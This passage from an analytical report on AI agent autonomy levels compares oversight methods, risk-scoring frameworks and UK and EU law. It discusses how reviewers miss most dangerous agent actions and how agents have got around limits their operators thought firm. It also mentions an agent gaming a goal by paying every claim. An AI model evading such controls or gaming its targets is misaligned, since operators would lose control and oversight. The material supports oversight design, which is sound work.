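Now suppose that once a week the refund agent sends a customer's order history to a stranger. A random sample of 300 from the week's 70,000 decisions has a 0.4% chance of including that message, so on average it would take more than four years for one to appear in the company's sample. The overall error rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it counts a privacy breach and a $5 overpayment as one mistake each.

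Risk-weighted sampling concentrates checks on cases where a serious mistake is more likely or would do more harm. The refund company could check every message that sends personal data to a new recipient, every payment to a new bank account and every large refund. This works if the dangerous cases share a feature that the log records, such as the amount or the recipient. If the message with the order history looks like a routine reply, the company will not find it by checking large payments.

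Bodkin and colleagues recommend such risk cues when failures are rare, but would keep some audits random so the organisation can track trends. Auditors may drop a case they picked themselves if the evidence suggests little risk, but they must complete the random ones. A refund company should adopt the same rule, because reviewers who can swap a difficult claim for an easy one will make the agent look better than it is.

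The two kinds of sample have different purposes. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) distinguishes between methods of testing language models that aim to estimate overall performance efficiently and those that aim to find failures a first round of testing missed. Pooling the two samples without weighting them gives a misleading error rate. Suppose the refund company checks all 140 of the week's large refunds and finds 7 errors, then checks 1,000 of the other 69,860 decisions and finds 5. Dividing 12 errors by 1,140 checks gives 1.1%. But 5 errors in 1,000 checks implies about 349 errors among all 69,860 ordinary decisions, so the estimate for the whole week is 356 errors in 70,000 decisions, or 0.5%.

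Another reason to keep some random checks is that a company might otherwise stop checking altogether. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers examined drafts written by AI. Their instructions set a penalty for each check and each missed error, so that checking every line was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 4.5%. When the researchers set the error rate at 2% and told the reviewers so, three in four checked nothing. That is sensible as long as the 2% is accurate, but a company that checks nothing won't notice if the rate rises to 10%.

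### Undoing the action and undoing its consequences

Outcome review relies on correcting mistakes afterwards, which can mean undoing an action or dealing with its consequences. Suppose a coding agent publishes a password in a public code repository. A developer notices and removes the file from the repository and its history. This undoes the action, but anyone who copied the password can still use it, so the company has to change the password and check its access logs for strangers. If someone has already used it to download customer data, the company can't take the data back.

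By contrast, the company may be unable to reverse a mistaken refund, but it loses $40 at most. Outcome review may therefore suit an action that nobody can undo but has small consequences better than one that takes a click to undo but has large consequences.

Yoon says an agent should run unsupervised only when its work is "cheap to undo" and easy to check. A developer who thinks only about deleting the file might wrongly decide that publishing code meets the first condition. As one precaution against this kind of mistake, PostHog's automated approver sends any code change containing certain keywords to a person.

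The timing of the review also affects how much the company can repair. If an agent leaks a password on Monday and the company reviews its work on Friday, anyone could have used the password in those four days. If the agent underpays a refund, the same delay means the customer waits a few days for the rest of the money. A company could therefore review small payments weekly but check anything involving passwords or personal data within the hour, or require approval beforehand.

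### Twice the code and fewer human readers

Osmani observes in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company where AI changed this. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

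| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled, although He and colleagues can confidently link only about a 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number per reviewer doubled. People continued to approve about half of all pull requests without commenting.

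Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Reverts per developer increased by an estimated 1.4 times, but the number of all pull requests grew faster, by 1.8 times.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code more often. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that these developers were simply busier.

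He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but the results don't show that quality stayed the same. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to remove it. The revert rate therefore doesn't count faults that nobody has found, faults that a developer repaired with new code, or code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may also take longer to find, so the revert rate could stay low even if quality had fallen. The researchers warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

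Outcome data from open-source projects also need to be read with caution. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents and a matched group of people, from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people. Codex's code may have been better, or fewer people may have examined it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. The paper also counts later fixes to agents' merged code, which revert rates leave out. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) concludes that neither a successful merge nor a quick one is a reliable sign of good code.

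The refund company would get an even more lopsided picture if it judged its agent by how many decisions it later reversed. A customer whose valid claim was refused will often complain, and the company will reverse the decision, but a customer who received $40 too much has little reason to mention it. If the agent became more generous to everyone, complaints and reversals would fall while the company lost more money. The company would be most likely to discover this by checking a random sample of paid claims.

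## Choosing, enforcing and checking an agent's level

A company can choose approval, supervision by exception or outcome review separately for different parts of its agent's work. The refund agent reads orders, writes to customers and pays them, and a mistake in each costs a different amount. The company therefore has to decide what a level applies to before choosing the level.

### What one number leaves out

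Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that most debates about autonomy confuse how far a person lets one agent go alone with how well that person can coordinate many agents. A ladder with a single number, such as a widely cited one by the programmer Steve Yegge, can't show the difference. Suppose the refund company adds 19 agents for work such as deliveries, stock and complaints, and one manager handles the exceptions from all 20. Each agent may have the same level that the refund agent had by itself, but coordinating 20 agents is a very different job from supervising one. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, likewise proposes a multidimensional version of an Amazon Web Services scheme that sorts agents into four scopes.

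Osmani keeps the levels but assigns them to tasks, and expects an engineer to use several in one day. The question for each task is "what level does this task deserve, and what verification makes that level defensible?" For example, an agent should pursue a goal by itself only if software can measure when to stop, as with "make this page usable within one second" but not "improve the user experience". A measurable goal can still be a bad one. A refund agent told to close every claim within a day could do so by paying all of them, whether or not they were valid.

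Reavis argues that an agent that works alone within boundaries may pose little risk if its actions are easy to reverse, but a great deal if it moves money or changes running software. Reavis therefore suggests a table that sets controls for each combination of level and capability. An agent that makes payments would need approval for each payment at level 1, a cap on batches at level 2, and limits on amounts and recipients at level 3. An agent that runs code might need a sandbox at every level.

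The company has to choose a level of autonomy for each kind of action, based on how much harm a mistake could do and what a check can prevent.

### When a review pays for itself

A review pays for itself when the chance of harm, times the reviewer's catch rate, times the loss, exceeds the cost of the review. The gain can be small. In a hypothetical example, 0.5% of refund claims contain an error that costs $50, and a 15-second review costs 12.5 cents and catches 60% of errors. The review saves 15 cents a claim, for a net gain of 2.5 cents, or $250 a day at 10,000 claims a day.

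Reviewers also reject some correct decisions. If they reject 1% of them, and each wrong rejection costs the company $5 in complaints and repeated work, that adds another 5 cents a claim. The gain of $250 a day becomes a loss of about the same size. For small refunds, the answer depends on details that few companies will have measured.

Suppose a coding agent is about to run a script on the company's main database, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the script will destroy data worth $500,000. The expected loss is $50. A five-minute review by an engineer paid $90 an hour costs $7.50, so it covers its cost if the engineer catches at least 15% of destructive scripts. An engineer who catches half of them prevents an average loss of $25 per review. One who does no better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, prevents an average loss of $6.80, slightly less than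 the review costs.

The company may have a cheaper way to reduce the same risk. If it keeps a backup that the agent can't delete and that can be restored for $5,000, the expected loss falls from $50 to 50 cents, and even a perfect reviewer isn't worth $7.50 of an engineer's time. An automated reviewer that stops 89% of destructive scripts would leave an expected loss of $5.50, which is also less than the engineer's time costs. The value of a human review therefore depends on which other protections the company already has.

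The rule has two weaknesses when losses are rare and large. The first is that nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is really 1 in 10,000. To support a figure that low at 95% confidence, the company would need about 30,000 runs without a disaster. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $500. The second is that an average gives one loss of $500,000 the same weight as 10,000 losses of $50. A small company could absorb the refunds over a few years but go bankrupt from the database loss, so it should pay for more protection than the rule suggests.

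### Two questions and five kinds of action

Most teams won't estimate probabilities for every task. Yoon instead suggests that PostHog's engineers ask whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. The two answers determine which of four levels of autonomy the agent gets.

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Level 3: the agent works alone | Level 2: the agent does the work, with a safety check before release |
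| **Hard to check** | Level 1: a person judges the results | Level 0: the agent only assists |

One PostHog engineer had to change an assumption built indirectly into every feature flag, the switches that turn parts of a product on for particular customers. No simple search could find all the affected code, and mistakes would have reached live customers, so the core of the job was level 0 and he did it by hand. He gave agents the routine work of copying the new logic into PostHog's software kits for other programming languages. Splitting a task this way can let an agent do much of it without raising the level of the dangerous part.

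The two questions correspond roughly to quantities in the rule. Work that is easy to check has a high catch rate or a low review cost, and a mistake that is easy to undo has a small loss. Yoon deliberately leaves out the rule's other quantity, the probability of a mistake, arguing that the right level has "nothing to do with the model, and everything to do with the *task*". Yoon compares trusting an agent more because its model improved to skipping the seat belt in a nicer car.

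A better model doesn't make a sent email easier to recall, but it can change whether a review is worthwhile. If a mistaken refund costs $50 and a new model cuts the refund agent's error rate from 0.5% to 0.05%, the expected loss per refund drops to 2.5 cents, which is less than a 15-second review costs. The company also needs to know if a new model is worse.

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, security specialist Lenny Zeltser (2026) proposes a table with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes could do serious damage or be hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the agent may act, who is accountable for it, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and what would be a reason to reconsider the agent's level. Zeltser treats a change of model as such a reason. Zeltser wrote the table for security teams but says the same columns would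 suit an agent that pays invoices.

In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, each with its own level of autonomy. At the lowest level, Manual, a person does everything. At Advisory the agent recommends, at Supervised it acts after approval, and at Conditional it acts within limits. At Independent it acts alone and a person audits the results afterwards. Few other scales have a level for outcome review. Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because the agent no longer needs approval to act.

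For the refund agent, a company might fill in the autonomy decisions like this:

| Kind of action | Example | Level | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up an order | Independent | Monthly audit of which records the agent opened |
| Write | Record a decision on the claim | Independent | Friday sample |
| Send | Reply to the customer | Conditional | An employee approves anything that isn't a standard reply |
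| Spend | Pay a refund | Conditional up to $200, Supervised above | An employee approves larger payments |
| Delete | Erase a customer's account | Advisory | An employee does it |

The row might name the head of customer service as the person who answers for the agent, and expire in six months.

Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails from employees' mailboxes. It can read every mailbox fairly safely, though a wrong read may expose private data. Deletion is riskier because one mistake can destroy a legitimate message. If the agent instead moves suspicious messages to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them, the company can let it handle routine removals alone. As with the database backup, making the action reversible lets the company give the agent more autonomy without finding a better reviewer.

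Many companies have nothing like this table. Zeltser cites the 2026 SANS AI Survey, in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy and 39% said they used it informally with no policy. These figures cover generative AI in general and don't show how many organisations set levels for agents, but they suggest that many would be starting from scratch, as Reavis also estimates.

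### Multiplying four scores

A company with hundreds of AI systems may want to compare them on one scale and spend most of its effort on the riskiest. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) gives a formula for this:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can act without approval, and permission is what it can read, change or delegate. Impact is the most harm that a single failure could plausibly cause. An assessor scores each factor 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) and multiplies the four scores, giving a result from 1 to 81.

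The Alliance also describes three risk tiers, which determine how many of its controls a company should apply. Its catalogue now has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). A low-risk system needs the basics, such as access control and data protection. A medium-risk system also needs thorough logging, model tests and an incident plan. A high-risk system needs nearly all the controls, with independent audits at least once a year.

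The Cloud Security Alliance puts a shop's support bot that issues refunds under preset rules in the medium tier, because a mistake may lose money or annoy a customer but won't endanger the business. That judgement is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the formula, because the Alliance doesn't specify which scores belong to which tier. If an assessor rates the refund agent 2 on every factor, its score is 16. That makes it low risk if the company divides the range from 1 to 81 into equal thirds, but high risk if the company starts the high tier at 7.

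The individual scores are uncertain too. Under the guidance, systems that influence customers' experience have medium criticality, but assessors should raise the score for systems that control payments. Permission is medium for "targeted write operations" and high for writing to production systems, and issuing a refund fits both descriptions. One careful assessor could score the refund agent 2, 2, 2 and 1, which multiply to 8, while another could score it 3, 2, 3 and 2, which multiply to 36.

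In its published example, the Cloud Security Alliance gives an agent that can change access policies in live systems scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3, but lists their product as 48 instead of 54. *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), the Alliance's article announcing the method, repeats the error. No four scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48, and the guidance also mentions a "five-point" scale while listing three values, so the total may be left over from an earlier version.

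A more serious problem is that the scores are ranks. A 3 means more than a 2, but not necessarily one and a half times as much. Multiplying the scores treats them as quantities, so the choice of numbers can decide which system looks riskier. A system scored 3, 3, 1 and 1 gets 9, and one scored 2, 2, 2 and 1 gets 8. If the Alliance had numbered the same three ranks 1, 3 and 4, the order would be reversed, with the first system getting 16 and the second 27.

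The formula also gives approval a fixed benefit. Moving an agent from high autonomy to low divides its score by three, which would be accurate if approval prevented two thirds of the expected loss. Reviewers in the 2026 experiments caught between about 14% and 76% of harmful actions. At 14%, approval reduces the loss by about a seventh, but the score still falls by two thirds. The Alliance also defines impact as the harm possible "given the permissions and autonomy you granted", so an assessor who follows the definitions counts permissions and autonomy twice.

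The Cloud Security Alliance prefers to multiply the scores because a small improvement in one factor visibly lowers the total, which may motivate teams to make it. For comparing systems, the Alliance's advice to keep the four separate scores is better, because two systems with the same total can have very different weaknesses. Separate scores also let a manager see what to fix, such as a 3 for permission.

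### Letting the worst score decide

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has companies score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, its reach into other systems, the sensitivity of its data and whether its actions are reversible. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, a rule meant to prevent several low scores from hiding a high one. The top autonomy level, at which the user only observes, also puts an agent in that tier. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member.

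Companies also average the twelve scores, with 1.5 as the border between low and medium risk, but the average doesn't affect the tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and one such score already rules out the low tier, so in effect the highest score decides.

The developers scored seven typical agents and rated four high risk, three medium and none low. Even a tool that only completes lines of code is medium risk, because it remembers the session and can see confidential code. The developers accept that this may seem too restrictive, but they argue that harmless properties should never cancel out a dangerous one, and that early warnings give teams time to add protections.

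Much still depends on the assessor. The refund agent, for example, belongs to two groups that the developers rate differently. They rate "autonomous agents", which include customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently, as high risk, and agents that handle payments and claims as medium risk.

The medium rating also seems to conflict with the method's definitions. An agent with full authority to carry out transactions should score 3 for "action authority", which would make it high risk. Yet the developers give their typical transaction agent a 1, the score for software that only reads or advises. They describe these scores as illustrative and name subjective scoring as a limitation. If the developers can give scores that conflict with their own definitions, two departments of one company probably will too.

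A high tier calls for controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps board approval, which would be hard to justify for an agent that pays $20 refunds under a firm limit. The method is more useful for ensuring that somebody notices a dangerous property than for deciding what to do about it.

### Putting the limit where the agent can't change it

A level on paper has no effect until something in the software holds the agent to it. Reavis gives the example of a policy that restricts an agent to test systems while the agent has working access to live ones. Such a policy is meaningless, because nothing prevents the agent from acting there. Reavis suggests the following controls and sign-offs for each level:

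| Level | Main controls | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, recommends only | Checks on output quality and leaks of information | Not specified |
| 1, approval of each action | A gate that holds every action until a person decides | Business owner |
| 2, approval of a plan | Enforcement of the plan's scope, progress monitoring, a way to pause, checkpoints for rollback | Manager and security team |
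| 3, acts within boundaries | Boundaries that software can check and enforce, escalation, logs of the agent's decisions | Formal review board |
| 4, people watch for anomalies | Continuous monitoring, anomaly detection, a fast off-switch, full logs | Executive, with a written acceptance of the risk |
| 5, sets its own goals | None adequate today | Nobody |

Reviews would also become more frequent, perhaps from once a year at level 1 to once a week at level 4. Having to persuade more senior people gives a team a reason to ask for only the autonomy it needs. These are one practitioner's proposals, and Reavis reports no evidence that companies that follow them have fewer incidents.

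The refund company could put its $200 limit in the agent's instructions or in the payment system. A limit that is only in the instructions works as long as the agent reads the claim correctly, remembers the rule and isn't persuaded by a customer that an exception applies. If the payment system rejects any refund above $200 that an employee hasn't approved, the limit holds whatever the agent decides. Agents have sometimes found ways around limits that their operators thought were firm, so the agent should have no access to the software that enforces the limit.

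The payment system should also apply the limit to the total refunds for each order and each customer. Otherwise, an agent that may pay up to $200 at a time could settle a $390 claim in two payments of $195, perhaps because it treats the two items in the order as separate claims. A cap on total refunds per hour would catch a fault that makes the agent pay thousands of small claims it should have refused. Engineers call a control that halts the system at such a threshold a circuit breaker, and the Cloud Security Alliance recommends practising its use in drills.

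Restricting an agent's access achieves much of the same result with less effort. If an agent can't delete customer accounts, the company doesn't need a rule about when it may delete them. Zeltser quotes guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, that an agent which summarises email should not have permission to send or delete it. The Alliance likewise recommends giving agents fewer tools and using credentials that expire quickly.

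For rules that software can't check, such as "ask when the policy is unclear", the company still depends on the agent to follow them and on later checks.

### Promotion, demotion and drift

In the summary for SANS, Zeltser proposes that an agent's autonomy should be based on its record, be revocable and expire on a set date. An agent might start at the Supervised level, where a person approves each action, and move to Conditional once its record is good enough.

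That record depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch. Suppose the refund agent works under approval for a month, and the company counts the reviewers' rejections as errors. The agent makes 50 mistakes a day. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they will find about 7 of the 50, and the agent will appear to be wrong 0.07% of the time instead of 0.5%. Tired reviewers catch even fewer mistakes, so the agent would be given more autonomy sooner. A company should therefore base the decision on a separate audit of randomly chosen decisions, by people with time to examine each one.

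A company needs a threshold for demoting an agent. For the phishing agent, Zeltser suggests the company might withdraw autonomy after two wrongly removed messages in a quarter. An agent that wrongly removes an average of one message a quarter will, by chance, remove two or more in about 26% of quarters, or roughly once a year. That may be acceptable, since a needless demotion only adds some reviewing. The refund agent, however, would make two errors within the first hour.

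A large operation needs a threshold based on a rate. In a weekly sample of 300 refund decisions, an error rate of 0.5% should produce one or two errors. If the company acts on five or more, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, again roughly once a year. If the agent's error rate rises to 2%, the sample will reach five errors in about 70% of weeks, provided the auditor recognises them. The company would probably discover the problem within a fortnight.

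Reavis also raises the possibility that an agent could drop automatically from level 3, working within boundaries, to level 1, approval of each action, when software detects an anomaly or a security incident is under way. This is an attractive safeguard for a system that acts a few times an hour, but the refund company would suddenly have to approve every request, about 42 hours of work a day that nobody has been hired to do. Employees would probably approve requests in bulk or switch the safeguard off. The company could instead plan a smaller step, such as cutting the agent's limit from $200 to $50 and letting larger claims wait.

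Levels can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose the company gives the refund agent a tool for sending goodwill vouchers, then one for correcting delivery addresses. The approval gate covers only the payment tool, so the agent can now give away $100 in vouchers or redirect a parcel to a stranger without approval, while the company's records still show that a person approves everything above $200. Users also give the agent more autonomy whenever they click "don't ask again".

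The Cloud Security Alliance expects permissions and connections to expand over time and wants companies to rescore a system at each contract renewal and after any significant change. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* calls its result a static snapshot and recommends reassessing an agent when it gets new connections or access to more data. Reassessing after a change relies on somebody recognising that the change is significant, and the engineer who adds a voucher tool may not. Zeltser's expiry date is cruder but avoids this weakness, because the permission lapses unless someone renews it.

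### Checking a claimed level

Reavis's open questions include how an auditor could verify that an agent works at its claimed level. Researchers have suggested three approaches, but none can settle the question yet.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to an agent's developer. Other developers, and other agents that might work with the certified agent, could use the certificate to learn how it behaves. For example, a company connecting its refund agent to a supplier's fraud-checking agent could find out whether the supplier's agent asks anyone before it blocks a customer. This would help most where the company can't inspect the supplier's software.

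A certificate would be reliable only for the version that the outside body examined, because the developer can change an agent's autonomy with a setting. To be useful to a buyer, the certificate would have to name the model, tools and permissions, and lapse when any of them changed. For products that developers update every few weeks, the outside body would have to work very quickly or automate most of the examination.

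Feng and colleagues also suggest letting a user work with the agent during testing. Ordinary benchmarks measure how accurately an agent completes tasks by itself, so they don't show how it behaves when a person is available. The refund company could try this with 200 old claims, 40 of which lack a fact that the agent needs, and an employee ready to answer questions. If the agent asks about 35 of the 40 and few of the others, the company has some evidence that it consults people when necessary. If it asks about only 5 of the 40, the company can't rely on it to escalate, whatever level the developer assigned. The results depend on the claims chosen, and the agent may behave differently when an employee takes three hours to reply.

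The third approach is to read the code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, examined ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents. Three researchers rated each application, without running it, as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes, then agreed on a final rating. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

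| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the local machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of steps | No set end to the agents' exchanges | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
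| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Cihon and colleagues call the raters' overall agreement of 0.64 substantial. But the raters agreed least about what actions an agent could take, which is probably what a company most needs to know. Developers often add their own tools to the toolkit, and these are harder to find and assess than a standard setting. The sample was also small, and agents have changed a good deal since early 2025.

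Reading the code is cheap and safe, because nobody has to run a possibly dangerous agent, and it can reveal problems before release. It can also uncover a misleading label. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". With "always", the agent seeks a person's input after every step, which looks like approval before action. But an inspector who looked only for the word "always" would miss that the agent may continue after a delay without an answer if the developer has also set an automatic reply.

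Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting an agent's code can't show how the agent adapts to its users or to unusual conditions. Inspection also doesn't settle how to count human involvement. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

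A company that runs its own agent can check some assertions more directly. It can submit a test claim for $201 to see whether the payment system blocks payment without an employee's approval, then try two claims of $150 on the same order. It can also compare the agent's current tools with those it had on the day somebody approved its level.

It is harder to establish whether people are doing their part, but the logs help. If two employees on eight-hour shifts approved 10,000 refunds in a day, they had less than six seconds for each. Under the driving standard, a person asleep at level 3 is still the fallback-ready user. By the same logic, the agent would keep its level because its design still gives the employees the job of approving. An auditor should record both the level in the design and the time employees had for each approval.

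## Who is responsible at each level

If an employee approves a wrong refund after six seconds, the log records that employee as the person who decided, but that doesn't settle who is legally responsible. For cars, driving law sets out responsibility in detail, based on who had which task when something went wrong. The rules for software agents depend mostly on what a decision could do to someone, and less on the agent's level of autonomy.

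### When responsibility leaves the driver's seat

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". An SAE level 2 car can't qualify because its driver has to watch the road. The Act doesn't use the SAE numbers, but in practice the legal line falls between levels 2 and 3, where the person's role changes most under J3016.

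A manufacturer's choice of label isn't enough, because the government must authorise each self-driving feature for particular places and circumstances, after judging that the car can drive itself there safely and legally. The principles behind that judgement must aim for cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, whereas a J3016 level carries no safety requirement.

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), deals with the person in the driver's seat, known as the "user-in-charge". If a commuter has switched on an authorised feature and the car runs a red light, she commits no offence. She keeps this immunity if the car drifts into the wrong lane and she takes the wheel just before a collision, unless her own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car parked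 illegally, or being drunk in the driver's seat.

Her immunity can also end during a journey. The car may issue a "transition demand", which gives her a set time to take control. It must keep driving safely during that time and alert her again at the end. From then on she is responsible for the driving, even if she is asleep. However, the car must be able to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond, and she remains immune if an offence results from its failure to do so. In court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the time to take over had not run out. She would probably need the car's data to do this.

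| Situation | Approximate SAE level | Who answers for how the car drives |
|---|---|---|
| The driver has to watch the road | 0 to 2 | Driver |
| An authorised feature is on, with a person ready to take over | 3 | The company behind the feature |
| The time to take over has run out | 3 | The person, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response |
| An authorised feature is on, with no user-in-charge | 4 or 5 | The company behind the feature, with a licensed operator responsible for handling problems |

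### Who takes it on

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping the car up to the legal standard. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. Using a car on the road with neither a driver nor a licensed operator is an offence.

If a self-driving car runs a red light, the Act lets the government fine the manufacturer, order it to fix the fault, or make it compensate other road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". A court doesn't convict the manufacturer of the driving offence, although Interface, in its proposal for AI agents, describes the manufacturer as directly liable for such offences. People who hide safety information can be jailed for up to five years, or up to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a danger that then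 killed or seriously injured someone. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays crash victims promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

Nobody yet knows how well this works. The government can't authorise any car until its safety principles take effect. These were still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). A month later, companies were still testing driverless cars in London before a planned passenger service, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

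### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Interface points out that agents have no comparable authorisation scheme. The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose and applies its human oversight rules only to "high-risk" ones. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of high-risk fields. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but the same software probably would be if a public agency used it to decide welfare payments.

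Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an AI system can be high-risk whether or not a person takes part in its decisions, so a company can't avoid the category by adding an approver (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, this is because a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

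The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it halts safely

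Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the amount of oversight to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but it contains no scale of levels. The provider, the company that supplies the system, has to work out what this means for its product. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents following a fixed workflow may need little oversight and independent ones much stricter checks.

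Approval before every action is compulsory only for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. For other high-risk systems, supervision by exception seems acceptable if somebody can monitor the system and stop it. Reviewing a sample every Friday probably isn't enough on its own, because people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use.

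The company that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams tend to point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. A reviewer named on the chart who has 15 seconds for each decision arguably lacks the support the law requires.

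None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Most were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). When the rules do apply, Article 14 won't require reviewers to catch a minimum share of dangerous actions. A company could train its reviewers about automation bias, and they could still miss most dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did.

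### When a human decision doesn't count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the decision themselves.

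Much therefore depends on the word "solely". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts. A bank refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

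That case involved two companies, but the reasoning also fits an employee who routinely confirms what an agent proposes. Guidance from EU data protection authorities similarly requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture doesn't count. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber on similar grounds, finding that its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud.

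A high rate of agreement with an agent is poor evidence of rubber-stamping, because careful reviewers will also agree with an agent that is nearly always right. A regulator would learn more from how long reviewers spent on each case, what their screens displayed and how many planted errors they caught.

Refusing a $40 refund probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but refusing $2,000 to a customer who needs it for rent might. If the effect is significant enough, genuine approval by an employee keeps the decision outside the article. Under supervision by exception, decisions on claims that no employee sees are still solely automated, so the company needs one of the article's three exceptions. Outcome review has the same problem, and checking a random sample doesn't help a customer who wants a person to look at her own claim. The company also needs to review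 claims when customers ask, which the agent scales largely omit.

### Singapore's framework and the standards bodies

Singapore's IMDA published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. Following it is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA advises them to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, and to divide responsibility clearly among the teams and suppliers involved. It also advises reserving approval for significant checkpoints, which would suit a company that approves large refunds and monitors small ones.

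The readings in this table are inferences from the wording of the three sets of rules:

| Rule | Approval before action | Supervision by exception | Outcome review alone |
|---|---|---|---|
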